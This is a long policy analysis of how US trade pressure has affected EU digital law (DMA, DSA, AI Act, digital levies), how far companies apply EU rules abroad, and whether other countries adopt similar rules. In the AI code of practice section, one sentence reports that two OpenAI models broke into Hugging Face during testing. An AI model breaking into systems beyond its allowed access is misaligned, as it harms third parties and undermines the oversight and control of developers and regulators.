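The Commission may choose which cases to take first and how to use its staff, provided it applies objective criteria and gives reasons. Delaying a case for a few days while another commissioner checks the evidence would almost certainly be lawful, but dropping it in exchange for a lower tariff after confirming a breach would probably be unlawful. Küsters considers the law here largely untested and notes that courts demand strong evidence of an improper purpose.

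Getting a case to court would also be difficult. A company that escapes a fine has no reason to sue, and its competitors have no right under the DMA to make a formal complaint or receive a reasoned decision. If the Commission delays, there is no decision for a court to annul, so a claimant would have to argue that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The European Parliament or a member government could bring such a case without showing that the delay had harmed it. Küsters thinks the DMA's wording might help them, because under it the Commission "shall" take the necessary action to monitor compliance.

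The rule also makes it risky for the EU to use DMA fines as retaliation. If the Commission fined an American company mainly to gain leverage in a trade dispute, the company could ask the court to annul the fine.

### Would an independent authority help?

In a March 2026 Bruegel paper, the economist Mario Mariniello proposed a separate EU authority to enforce digital rules. Küsters supports the idea. His version would take over DMA cases from the Commission and have a fixed-term mandate and a protected budget, to make it independent like the European Central Bank. He also worries about the AI Act, because the AI Office is part of the Commission and open to the same pressure.

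The proposal addresses the problem in the two Google cases, where people responsible for trade or for the whole Commission reportedly overruled the competition commissioner. It could also make tariff threats less useful, because the Commission could no longer withdraw a fine in return for lower tariffs.

But the EU treaties guarantee the central bank's independence, and the EU's courts have limited how much discretion lawmakers can give new agencies. An authority as independent as Küsters wants might need a treaty change, which every member state would have to ratify. The authority would also decide on fines without being responsible for the tariffs that might follow, and governments whose exporters faced those tariffs might not accept that for long.

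It also would not protect the rules themselves. If Washington could no longer bargain over individual fines, it would have more reason to press Parliament and the member governments to rewrite the DMA.

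## Did the EU change its laws because of US pressure?

The EU has not amended the DMA or the DSA, the two laws Washington attacks most. Since early 2025 it has withdrawn a bill on liability for AI, delayed part of the AI Act and left a digital tax out of a budget proposal. It would probably have withdrawn the bill and delayed the AI Act provisions without any tariffs. The omission of the tax is harder to explain without American pressure, and EU leaders revived the tax in November 2026.

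| Law or proposal | What happened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive | Commission announced its withdrawal on 11 February 2025 | Withdrawn, with official notice on 6 October 2025 |
| AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | Start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | Amendment in force since 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI inside products | Start moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 | Same amendment |
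| AI Act: general-purpose models | No delay | Duties apply since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU digital levy | Missing from the July 2025 budget proposal, back in November 2026 | Under negotiation |
| DMA and DSA | No change to the text | In force |

### The AI Liability Directive

The directive would have made it easier to sue over harm involving AI. For example, job applicants wrongly rejected by a company's software usually can't see how the software works, so they struggle to prove that the company was at fault. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault caused the software's decision.

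On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The same day, US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. His speech can hardly have caused the withdrawal, since the Commission prepares the work programme weeks in advance. Trump signed his memorandum on foreign digital rules ten days after the announcement. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission but adds that the proposal's prospects already looked poor.

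The proposal also had opponents in Europe. The European Parliament's internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary, according to *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's summary of the bill's progress. In October 2024 the EU had adopted a new Product Liability Directive that covers software, which raised the question of whether it needed a second law. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that the proposal would have led to different rules in each country, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025).

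The Commission was also withdrawing other stalled bills. On 16 July 2025 it formally withdrew the AI liability directive and a proposal on which country's law applies when one company sells its unpaid claims to another, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records. It gave the same reason for both, although the second was not part of the dispute with Washington. Trump was threatening a 30% tariff that week, but the Commission had already announced the withdrawals in February.

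Still, the Commission gave up on the directive earlier than it had to. Poland, which chaired most Council meetings in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing work on it. The Commission had sent Parliament and the Council an updated text in July 2024, only seven months before the withdrawal, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. In between, the EU adopted the product liability law, Trump won the US election and a new Commission took office. The dates alone can't show which of these mattered most.

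Axel Voss, the German MEP in charge of the bill, complained that the Commission had chosen an approach that "only benefits Big Tech", according to the law firm Wiggin. He may be right about who benefits, but that doesn't show that American companies or officials caused the withdrawal.

### Why the EU delayed part of the AI Act

The push for lighter EU rules began before Trump's tariff threats. In September 2024, two months before his re-election, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission on why Europe's economy was falling behind. He blamed weak productivity growth, especially in technology, and listed complex EU rules among the causes.

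On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). It said it wanted to make Europe more competitive and reduce regulatory burdens. The European standards bodies had also missed their April 2025 deadline for the technical standards that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act's high-risk duties. These standards explain in detail how to test a system or keep records. Without them, a bank with an AI system for credit decisions would have had to work out for itself what the law required.

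European companies and governments also asked for a delay. In July 2025, more than 40 companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first. Draghi recommended pausing the high-risk rules that September, and France and Germany jointly asked for a one-year delay the day before the Commission made its proposal. The European Parliament backed a delay by 569 votes to 45 in March 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

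The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the EU had also discussed changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. But the EU's choice of which rules to delay doesn't match American interests very well. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which affect employers, banks, police forces and makers of medical devices, many of them European. The rules for general-purpose models fall mostly on American developers, and the EU kept those on schedule. If the Commission had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would have delayed the rules for general-purpose models instead.

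The amendment also made the Act stricter in places. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Parliament had supported a ban on such "nudifier" systems in March, two months after the Commission began investigating X over Grok's sexualised images. The amendment also gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

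If the delay was a concession, the EU got little for it. Five days after the Commission proposed the delay, Lutnick was still asking for softer digital rules in return for a deal on steel.

A smaller change did help American model developers. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act, and it left out some demanding requirements from earlier drafts. The US government had lobbied against the code that spring. In *The EU must keep digital policy off the table*, a commentary for the Centre for European Reform, Meyers (2025) suggests that the Commission made many of the changes to spare European AI companies paperwork. Either US pressure or concern for European companies could explain the changes, since a shorter code suits both American and European developers.

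### Why the DMA and DSA stayed the same

American pressure has been most direct on the DMA and the DSA, but it has changed the text of those laws the least. The Commission's DMA review in April 2026 proposed no amendments. According to Meyers, there was "very little appetite" in Europe for undermining either law.

Part of the explanation is that the Commission can't amend a law without Parliament and the national governments. But it can propose an amendment, and it proposed one for the AI Act less than 16 months after that law entered into force. It could have done the same for the DMA.

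The laws' high political value, V in the bargaining model, probably mattered more. In *Why Europe’s Digital Rules Should Not be Part of the Trade War*, Scott (2025) argues that their main purpose is to solve problems inside the EU, such as terrorist content and the dominance of a few platforms. European companies also had less reason to oppose these laws than the AI Act's high-risk rules, which would have cost many of them money. Few European companies are large enough to be gatekeepers, and some compete with companies that are.

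### How the digital levy disappeared and came back

In July 2025 the Commission proposed an EU budget of about €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, with five new sources of revenue. A levy on digital companies was not among them. The US was still threatening a 30% tariff at the time.

Two days after the budget proposal, Meyers listed "home-grown hurdles" to the levy, including the difficulty of harmonising existing national taxes. He still advised the EU to present the decision to drop it as a win for Trump. A government may therefore describe a decision as a concession even when it would have made the same decision anyway.

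The hurdles don't fully explain the Commission's choice, because its own five proposals also needed unanimous approval, which Agence Europe described in 2026 as "hypothetical". The German government opposed one of them, CORE, an annual charge on all companies above a certain size. The Commission was therefore willing to propose an unpopular levy that would hit European companies, but left out one that would mostly hit American companies. American opposition is the most plausible reason. Alternatively, the Commission may have thought a new idea had a better chance, since its earlier plans for a digital levy had failed in 2019 and stalled in 2021.

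The European Parliament kept asking for a digital levy. Its version could raise up to €25 billion a year, according to figures Danuše Nerudová, a Czech member, gave Euronews (*EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually*, 2026). That was five times the Commission's estimate. National governments' negotiating draft in June 2026 still left out the levy. Later that month, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on countries that introduced digital taxes.

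On 21 November 2026, António Costa replaced CORE with a 3% levy in his compromise budget. The levy would apply to revenue from online advertising, digital intermediation such as marketplaces, and the sale of user data. It would cover companies with more than €750 million in worldwide turnover and at least €50 million from digital activities in the EU, according to Gulf News' *EU targets Big Tech with new tax to fund budget* (2026). These terms are close to those of the plan that had failed by 2019.

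The US State Department rejected the idea of any EU-wide digital services tax, Kitson reported on 26 November in *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (2026). That evening, Commission President von der Leyen said the tax had "broad support" among EU leaders, according to *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

The levy is a long way from becoming law. The leaders' summit ended without a budget deal, and in his text Costa mostly asks the EU institutions to start work on a directive and agree on it in 2027 if possible. Ireland and Sweden could each veto the levy. Sweden's Europe minister, Jessica Rosencrantz, said of new taxes in general, "It's money taken from somewhere else," and Ireland opposes the levy.

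The levy's return does suggest that the earlier threats had worked. Siegfried Mureșan, one of Parliament's budget negotiators, said trade threats from the Trump administration had become less likely after its losses in the midterm elections. Rudl (2026) adds in *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that Germany had resisted a digital tax partly to avoid angering Trump but was now reportedly open to one. In the model, this is a fall in q. V had also risen, because CORE had collapsed and the budget needed another source of revenue.

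The levy would raise about €5 billion a year, while a 25% American tariff would cost about €45 billion, based on the European Central Bank's growth estimate. On these rough figures, if revenue were the only benefit, the levy would be worthwhile only if the chance of such a tariff was below about 11%. Governments that support the levy must think the threat is mostly a bluff, or value the levy for more than its revenue.

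The EU's ability to retaliate had not improved in the meantime. Its €93 billion list was still suspended, and the Commission had not yet proposed ReadyEU. The levy came back because the American threat seemed weaker and the budget talks were stuck.

### National digital taxes

Several EU countries have kept their digital taxes. Austria has taxed online advertising at 5% since 2020, and France, Italy and Spain have 3% taxes on digital services. The Commission responded to Trump's June 2026 tariff threat by calling such taxes "non-discriminatory by design" and promising to "respond swiftly and decisively" to any tariffs, according to China Daily's *EU stands firm despite new US tariff threats* (2026).

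Governments have been more cautious about new or higher taxes. In October 2025, the lower house of the French parliament voted to double the French rate to 6%, although the government warned of American retaliation. The rate was still 3% in June 2026.

Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, proposed a charge on large platforms in 2025. China Daily wrote that Germany began drafting a law at the end of that year, but according to Rudl the plan never got beyond a vague announcement. Weimer's office told Rudl it was still reviewing the options. Poland and Belgium also announced in 2025 that they wanted a digital tax by about 2027.

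A threat may deter a new tax more easily than it gets an existing one repealed. Repealing a tax loses revenue and looks like surrender, while postponing a bill does a minister little harm. But new taxes often stall for domestic reasons too, and Germany's government had not agreed on how to design one.

### More influence on proposals than on laws

The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive and the delay of the AI Act had strong European causes, and US pressure was at most a secondary one. Three other decisions are hard to explain without that pressure. The Commission left the digital levy out of its 2025 budget proposal and put no explicit "Buy European" requirement into its cloud law, and the EU promised in the Turnberry deal not to adopt network usage fees.

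The answer depends heavily on what counts as a change. For example, the EU was unlikely to introduce network fees soon, but it had no domestic reason to promise a foreign government that it never would.

None of these three decisions weakened a law already in force. The Commission can drop a provision more easily before it publishes a proposal, because it doesn't need a vote and few people know what an earlier draft contained. Once the EU has adopted a law, Parliament, national governments and the companies that benefit can all defend it.

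Outsiders can therefore easily underestimate American influence. They would need internal documents to tell which ideas the Commission dropped because of US pressure and which it dropped because they were bad.

### Does simplification weaken the EU's influence abroad?

Critics of simplification can use Bradford's theory to argue that if the EU relaxes a rule, global companies have less to adopt elsewhere. CEPS thinks Draghi has urged the EU to give up its role as an economic regulator. It calls this premature and wants the EU to use its experience in setting standards to compete with China.

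Supporters reply that companies and governments won't follow a rule they can't apply. CEPS itself welcomes the simplification of some EU laws because friendly countries had complained that the carbon border levy and the supply chain rules were burdensome. Meyers also sees a case for lighter rules, citing worries that the GDPR has imposed high costs on European companies and slowed their use of digital technology. But he objects to making such changes to satisfy Trump, because that would make European policy harder for companies to predict.

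The supporters have the better case on the AI Act so far. The EU postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems instead of repealing them, and enforcing them without standards could have caused confusion and discouraged other countries from copying the law. National Law Review, a legal news site, warns companies not to read the amendment as a broad pause on AI regulation.

The way the EU handled the delay did some damage, however. It published the final text on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline. A company that had spent money to be ready on time gained nothing over a competitor that had waited, so both may wait next time. If the standards are ready and the EU still postpones the December 2027 date, companies will have good reason to doubt its other deadlines.

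Foreign governments that believe the EU gave in to US tariffs may expect the same treatment from Washington if they copy EU rules. The Commission can make this less likely by showing that it had its own reasons for its decisions, which is easier for the AI Act delay than for the missing digital levy.

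## Do companies still apply EU rules worldwide?

Companies often don't apply an EU rule outside Europe when they can cheaply offer a separate version there. Many were doing so years before the tariff threats. Apple's app stores, Google's search pages and the privacy terms of many American websites are already different for Europeans. AI models are harder to split into regional versions, but it is unclear how much EU law has changed them.

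### When is one version cheaper than two?

Two years before the AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tried to predict which EU technology rules companies would apply worldwide. They treated Bradford's condition of non-divisibility as a comparison of costs. In simplified form, a company that stays in Europe sells the European version everywhere if

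D > L + K

D is the cost of keeping separate versions. L is the revenue the company would lose by selling the European version elsewhere, and K is the extra cost of applying EU rules to customers there.

Suppose a phone maker must allow rival app stores in Europe. Keeping a separate European version would cost it €100 million a year, while allowing those stores everywhere would cost it €3 billion in lost commissions, so it will keep two versions.

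D depends largely on how early in production the versions have to separate. Tesla once reduced Autopilot's functions in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged, which was cheap because it could separate the versions late, with a software update. A rule about training data could require an earlier and more expensive split by forcing an AI developer to train a second model.

Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected most of the DMA and DSA to have little effect on how companies behave outside Europe. They thought the AI Act would spread further, particularly for medical devices and perhaps for some general-purpose models.

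### Earlier evidence from privacy law

The best data on whether companies apply EU rules worldwide concern the GDPR and mostly predate the tariff dispute. When the law took effect in 2018, Google and Facebook gave users everywhere essentially the same new privacy policy. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) examined whether other companies had done the same.

He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites between November 2017 and October 2019, then scored a sample by hand on nine GDPR requirements, such as the right to have data erased. Of 150 non-European sites popular in the United States, 52 met more than half of the requirements for European users by October 2018, but only 10 did for American users.

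Companies separated European users from others in different ways. Amazon rewrote its European policy and left its American one unchanged. Pinterest showed everyone the same text but reserved several rights for Europeans. Airbnb at first let all users ask it to erase their data, then in January 2019 limited this to "certain jurisdictions".

Two other studies found more spillover. *Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) reports that 75% of the firms in its sample used the same privacy policy for their American and European websites. A shared policy can still give American and European users different rights, as Pinterest's does, which may be one reason the studies' results differ. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites and found that even those the GDPR did not bind reduced their connections to outside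 technology providers in the law's first six months.

Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, measured how websites behave rather than what privacy policies they publish. They compared 420 popular sites, visited from servers in ten countries, apparently around January 2025. A cookie banner appeared in all ten countries on 119 of the sites (28%). Local law is unlikely to explain this in every country. South Korea, for example, also requires consent, but under 2% of popular Korean sites had a banner.

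However, a site can show a banner without tracking its visitors less. The same 420 sites connected to an average of 4.8 trackers when visited from Germany or Spain and 9.7 when visited from the other eight countries. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law mainly protects people in Europe, an effect they call a "Brussels shield".

### Phones, search and social networks

The DMA has spread less than the GDPR. Gatekeepers can tell roughly where their users are, and following the DMA elsewhere would cost them commissions or advertising revenue.

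| Company | Changes limited to Europe | Features delayed or withheld in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Other app stores and payment systems (2024), easier pairing for other companies' wearables (2026) | iPhone Mirroring (since 2024), Live Translation with AirPods (until late 2025), Siri AI on iPhones and iPads (2026) |
| Google | No flight-search box in results, a choice over whether Google's services share data (2024) | Bard chatbot (until July 2023), AI summaries in search (until March 2025) |
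| Meta | Subscription without advertising (2023), WhatsApp chats with users of other apps (2025) | Threads (until December 2023), Meta AI assistant (until March 2025) |

The DMA was not the reason for every delay. Google held back Bard mainly because of privacy law, for example.

These companies can vary their products by country and even by device. In late 2024 Google tested search results without its usual hotel features only in Germany, Belgium and Estonia. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would withhold its new assistant, Siri AI, from iPhones and iPads in the EU but offer it there on Mac computers and Vision Pro headsets. The Commission has designated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad under the DMA, but not those of the Mac and Vision Pro.

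Apple says in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that the Commission's interpretation of the DMA would give rival assistants direct access to private data and control over other apps. Apple proposed an intermediary program that would limit this access, with an 18-month transition, and says the Commission refused. This is Apple's own account, and the company may benefit if disappointed customers blame the Commission. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports that even the proposed compromise was specific to the EU.

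The DMA still has force inside Europe. Apple says in *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025) that if it released features such as iPhone Mirroring there without opening them to competitors, it would be fined and might have to stop selling products in the EU. Apple withheld the features rather than take that risk, as the market-access account would predict. But European users went without the features, and users elsewhere gained none of the openness the law was meant to bring.

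In 2025, a court in California gave American app developers one similar freedom when it ordered Apple to let them point customers to cheaper offers outside its store.

### Who signed the AI code of practice?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains duties that are mandatory under the AI Act, but signing the code is voluntary. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others have to show it in another way.

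About 26 companies initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Euronews reported in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

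The signatories generally offer the same models in Europe as elsewhere. Training a second advanced model just for Europeans would be very expensive, so any change the EU requires in training or safety testing will probably affect users everywhere. Much of the paperwork won't affect them, because it goes to the AI Office or to business customers.

It is harder to show that the EU caused any particular safety measure. Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code. 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists some of the practices OpenAI cites, including testing before release, outside experts who try to make models misbehave, and "system cards" that describe a model's risks.

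OpenAI published system cards in 2023, before the AI Act became law. Anthropic and Google also had safety frameworks before the code existed. The code may therefore have drawn on the companies' existing practices as much as it changed them, and it may now make those practices harder to abandon. California has also required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, so even a new document that applies worldwide may not be a response to EU law.

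The EU still has limited knowledge of what AI developers do outside Europe. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that, during testing, two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

Developers can also keep a model out of Europe. In 2024, Meta excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for its Llama models that process images. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Restricting access would protect Europeans, but it would change the model elsewhere only if the developer would rather fix it than lose the European market.

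### How have the 2022 predictions held up?

| Rule | Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DMA conduct rules | Little spread, because separate versions are cheap | Largely correct |
| General-purpose AI models | Spread likely for some | Plausible, but it is hard to separate EU influence from earlier company practice |
| High-risk AI in medical devices and machinery | Spread likely | No test until August 2028 |
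| High-risk AI for hiring and managing workers | Spread plausible | No test until December 2027 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Limited spread, unless customers see it as a sign of quality | Too early, since the duties began in August 2026 |

The correct prediction about the DMA is the most informative because it was made before the law applied and followed directly from the cost comparison. The prediction about general-purpose models was more cautious. The Commission's original bill had no specific duties for these models, so Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast depend on whether the final law would cover the models and whether compliance would require an early fork.

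Labels for AI-generated content may spread further than expected. EU law now requires machine-readable marks in synthetic images, audio, video and text, and visible notices in some cases. A company can easily show a notice only to Europeans, but an image made in Chicago may end up on a website in Paris. Marking everything could be simpler than guessing where each file will go. OpenAI and more than 180 other organisations have signed a separate EU code on such labels, and OpenAI embeds two kinds of marks in its output.

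### Did tariff threats change what companies do?

Companies were separating their European products well before Trump signed his memorandum on foreign digital rules in February 2025, so tariff threats cannot have started the practice. Amazon split its privacy policy in 2018, and Meta launched its European subscription in 2023. In 2024, Apple opened the iPhone to other app stores only in the EU and announced that it would delay iPhone Mirroring there.

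Apple withheld more features after the threats began. MacRumors' *Apple Will Delay Bringing New Features to Users in the EU* (2025) reports that Apple's legal vice-president, Kyle Andeer, told a Brussels workshop in June 2025 that the company was delaying new features for EU customers. But only three months earlier, the Commission had specified in detail which iPhone functions Apple had to open to competitors' devices. That gave Apple a new reason to withhold features, regardless of the US threats.

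American politics may have had more influence on content rules. Siegmann and Anderljung note that Google and Facebook applied an EU code of conduct on hate speech worldwide. In January 2025, shortly before Trump took office, Meta loosened its hate speech rules and announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, while keeping it in the EU. The code was voluntary and only one influence on Meta's rules. But separate versions hadn't suddenly become cheaper, so cost alone doesn't explain the change.

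### Do companies resist more because Washington supports them?

Some companies have openly asked for American support. When Mark Zuckerberg announced the changes at Meta, he said the company would work with Trump to push back against foreign governments going after American companies. After the Commission fined Meta in April 2025, its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, described the required change to its business as in effect a "multi-billion-dollar tariff", which was close to the administration's own argument. A trade association representing Apple, Google and Meta regularly lists the DMA as a foreign trade barrier in its submissions to USTR, and did so before Trump returned to office.

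Lobbying against a rule is different from asking for tariffs on European goods, and companies' private requests to the White House have not been disclosed. It is unclear whether the companies prompted the tariff threats or only welcomed them.

In September 2025, Apple asked the EU to repeal the DMA, according to Fortune (2025). The Commission replied that it had "absolutely no intention" of doing so. Apple also blamed the Commission's "radical interpretations" of the law for the delayed features in a paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register. This lobbying fits the idea that American support has made companies bolder, but Apple and Meta had already challenged the Commission in court over the DMA in 2023, when Joe Biden was president.

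Their conduct since 2025 has also been less defiant than their language. MacRumors reported in May 2026 that Apple had updated the iPhone to comply with the DMA, giving European users easier pairing and notification forwarding for other companies' wearables. Most large American developers signed the AI code even though their government had lobbied against it. Meta refused, but American government support cannot by itself explain why, because Google and Microsoft had the same support and signed.

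The AI Office may soon provide a better test. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If a developer refused to answer and the US government defended the refusal, the case that American support encourages resistance would be much stronger.

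## Are other governments still adopting EU-style rules?

Other governments are still adopting EU-style technology rules, though often in milder versions. Japan has opened up smartphones much as the DMA does, and South Korea and Vietnam have passed AI laws that resemble the AI Act. But Canada and India have dropped their digital taxes, and ten governments have signed agreements with the United States that bar such taxes if they discriminate against American companies.

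### What the American trade agreements forbid

Since October 2025 the United States has signed a series of "agreements on reciprocal trade", in which another government accepts American demands in the hope of lower tariffs. *The New Containment Doctrine*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that the Trump administration is using these agreements to stop EU-style digital rules from spreading, because it could not get the EU to repeal its own.

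Most of these limits come from two clauses. In one, the other government promises not to impose digital services taxes "that discriminate against U.S. companies in law or in fact". A tax discriminates in law if its text singles out foreign companies, and in fact if the text is neutral but American companies are treated worse in practice. In the other clause, the government promises not to use measures that discriminate against American digital services or products. This clause does not name the DMA, but USTR could use it against a similar law.

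Neither clause defines discrimination. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) points out that whether a law discriminates could depend on its effect or its purpose, and that the texts leave unclear whether a legitimate aim would excuse discrimination. Only Malaysia's agreement has a footnote confirming the country's "right to regulate in the public interest". CSIS suspects that the United States tightened its terms afterwards. But Cambodia's agreement has no such footnote, and the United States announced both agreements on the same day, according to Pepper, Plowgian and Turley (2025). Malaysia may instead have bargained harder.

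CSIS says both that "at least nine" and that "at least eight" countries have accepted such language. It lists eight, six with signed agreements (Argentina, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia and Malaysia) and two with non-binding frameworks (Ecuador and Thailand). The ninth may be the joint framework with Switzerland and Liechtenstein, which covers only digital taxes.

The published texts show both clauses in ten agreements. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions* quotes them from nine full agreements, the six on CSIS's list plus Bangladesh, Taiwan and Ecuador. Bangladesh's second clause covers digital products but not services. The tenth is the text agreed with Jordan in July, the White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Hashemite Kingdom* (2026). Greer also counted ten signed agreements in October 2026, according to IANS's *Trump has remade global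 trade order* (2026).

A signed agreement enters into force only after both sides complete their own procedures and notify each other. None of CSIS's six agreements had reached that point when the study appeared. *Acuerdo con Estados Unidos* (Muñoz Pederzoli, 2026) reported that Argentina's was still not in force in mid-September 2026. In late October, Guatemalan businesses counted 20 laws that their country had to reform to comply with its agreement, according to Prensa Libre's *Guatemala debe reformar 20 leyes para cumplir acuerdo comercial con EE. UU* (2026).

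It is unclear whether Malaysia has left its tariff agreement with the US. *Malaysia is the first country to cancel the US tariff agreement*, an article from the WTO Center in Vietnam, reports that Malaysia withdrew after the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs. But Greer's total matches the ten published texts only if Malaysia's is still included.

Some of these governments gave up little. Malaysia, Cambodia and Thailand had no digital services tax when they agreed not to introduce a discriminatory one, according to Regfollower, a tax news site. Argentina conceded more as talks went on. Its November 2025 framework contained no pledge on digital taxes, as Bloomberg Tax's *US Ramps Up Digital Services Tax Fight Through Fresh Trade Deals* (2025) noted, but the final agreement contains one.

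Argentina also agreed to treat the United States as an adequate destination for personal data under existing Argentine law, according to KPMG's *Trade agreement frameworks include commitments to refrain from discrimination* (2025). The EU lets personal data flow freely to Argentina because it considers Argentine privacy protection comparable to its own, and it may reconsider if Argentina passes European data on to the United States too easily.

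In return, these governments got little protection from new tariffs. Jordan's agreement still allows the United States to impose additional tariffs to counter unfair trade practices or protect its economic security. Thailand announced on 17 November 2026 that its agreement was "substantially concluded", and eight days later USTR included Thailand in the findings of its investigation into excess capacity. Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete'* (2026) had noted that the joint announcement did not mention that investigation.

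### How six larger economies responded

| Country and rule | American pressure | Economic leverage | Security ties | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: 3% digital services tax | Trump broke off trade talks in June 2025 | Sends three-quarters of its goods exports to the US, but had retaliated that March | NATO, joint air defence | Dropped the tax within two days; trade talks unresolved in October 2026 |
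| India: 6% levy on online advertising | New tariffs due in April 2025 | Huge market; about a fifth of goods exports go to the US | No American defence guarantee | Abolished the levy in April 2025 |
| South Korea: platform bills | Warnings in 2024, tariff talks in 2025, draft trade cases in 2026 | Ships, chips and large investments in the US | About 28,500 American troops | Gave up a DMA-style plan in 2024; promised equal treatment in November 2025 |
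| Brazil: digital markets bill | Section 301 case, then a 25% tariff in July 2026 | Only about 12% of exports go to the US; has a retaliation law | No American bases | Had not withdrawn the bill by early 2026 |
| Japan: smartphone law | Complaints from USTR and Trump's general threat of August 2025 | Large investor in the US; about a fifth of exports go there | About 55,000 American troops | In full effect since December 2025 |
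| United Kingdom: 2% digital tax and a competition law | Demands to repeal the tax during the 2025 trade talks | Buys more American goods than it sells to the US, by American figures | NATO, shared intelligence, American-built nuclear missiles | Kept the tax; applies the competition law cautiously |

Canada's tax was law but had not yet raised any money. The first payments, covering revenue since 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. Trump ended trade talks with Canada because of the tax on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced that it would rescind the tax. Less than two weeks later, Trump threatened a 35% tariff on Canadian goods anyway.

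The tax would have raised far less than even a small US tariff on Canadian goods, which explains much of Canada's decision. Its parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or roughly US$1 billion a year. Canada sold the United States about US$410 billion of goods in 2024, so a one-percentage-point tariff on all of them would have collected about four times as much a year.

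India's case is weaker evidence of American influence. India abolished a separate 2% levy on online sales in 2024, according to Global Trade Alert, a monitoring service, so it was already withdrawing from such taxes before Trump was re-elected. The second repeal came days before Trump's April 2025 tariffs, which does suggest a goodwill gesture. If so, it gained India little, and by August the country faced American tariffs of 50%, half of that over its purchases of Russian oil.

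South Korea retreated twice, the first time while Joe Biden was president. In 2024 its competition authority gave up a plan for a DMA-style law after Republicans in Congress had warned of retaliation, according to Stienon's *How Europe Can Expand Digital Trade to Challenge Big Tech's Anti-Regulatory Push* (2025). Korean internet companies had also opposed the plan. Supporters then proposed a narrower bill on how platforms treat the shops that sell through them, partly to avoid a comparison with the DMA. The US government objected to that too. In November 2025 South Korea promised, in a joint text with the United States, not to discriminate against American companies in its digital laws, including those on platform regulation and network usage fees.

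The pressure continued after that promise. In April 2026 Greer told Congress that USTR had possible Section 301 cases "in draft" and wanted "outcomes" from South Korea, Australia and the EU, according to The Korea Times' *USTR seeks 'outcomes' on digital regulation with S. Korea, Australia, EU*.

Brazil's government sent its digital markets bill to Congress in September 2025, two months after USTR opened its trade case, so it knew the risk. The bill would create a special department to supervise platforms of "systemic relevance" and includes duties to share data and work with competitors' services, much like the DMA. Brazil was more careful about taxation. According to Global Trade Alert, it delayed a bill for a digital services tax because of trade negotiations before introducing it in July 2025.

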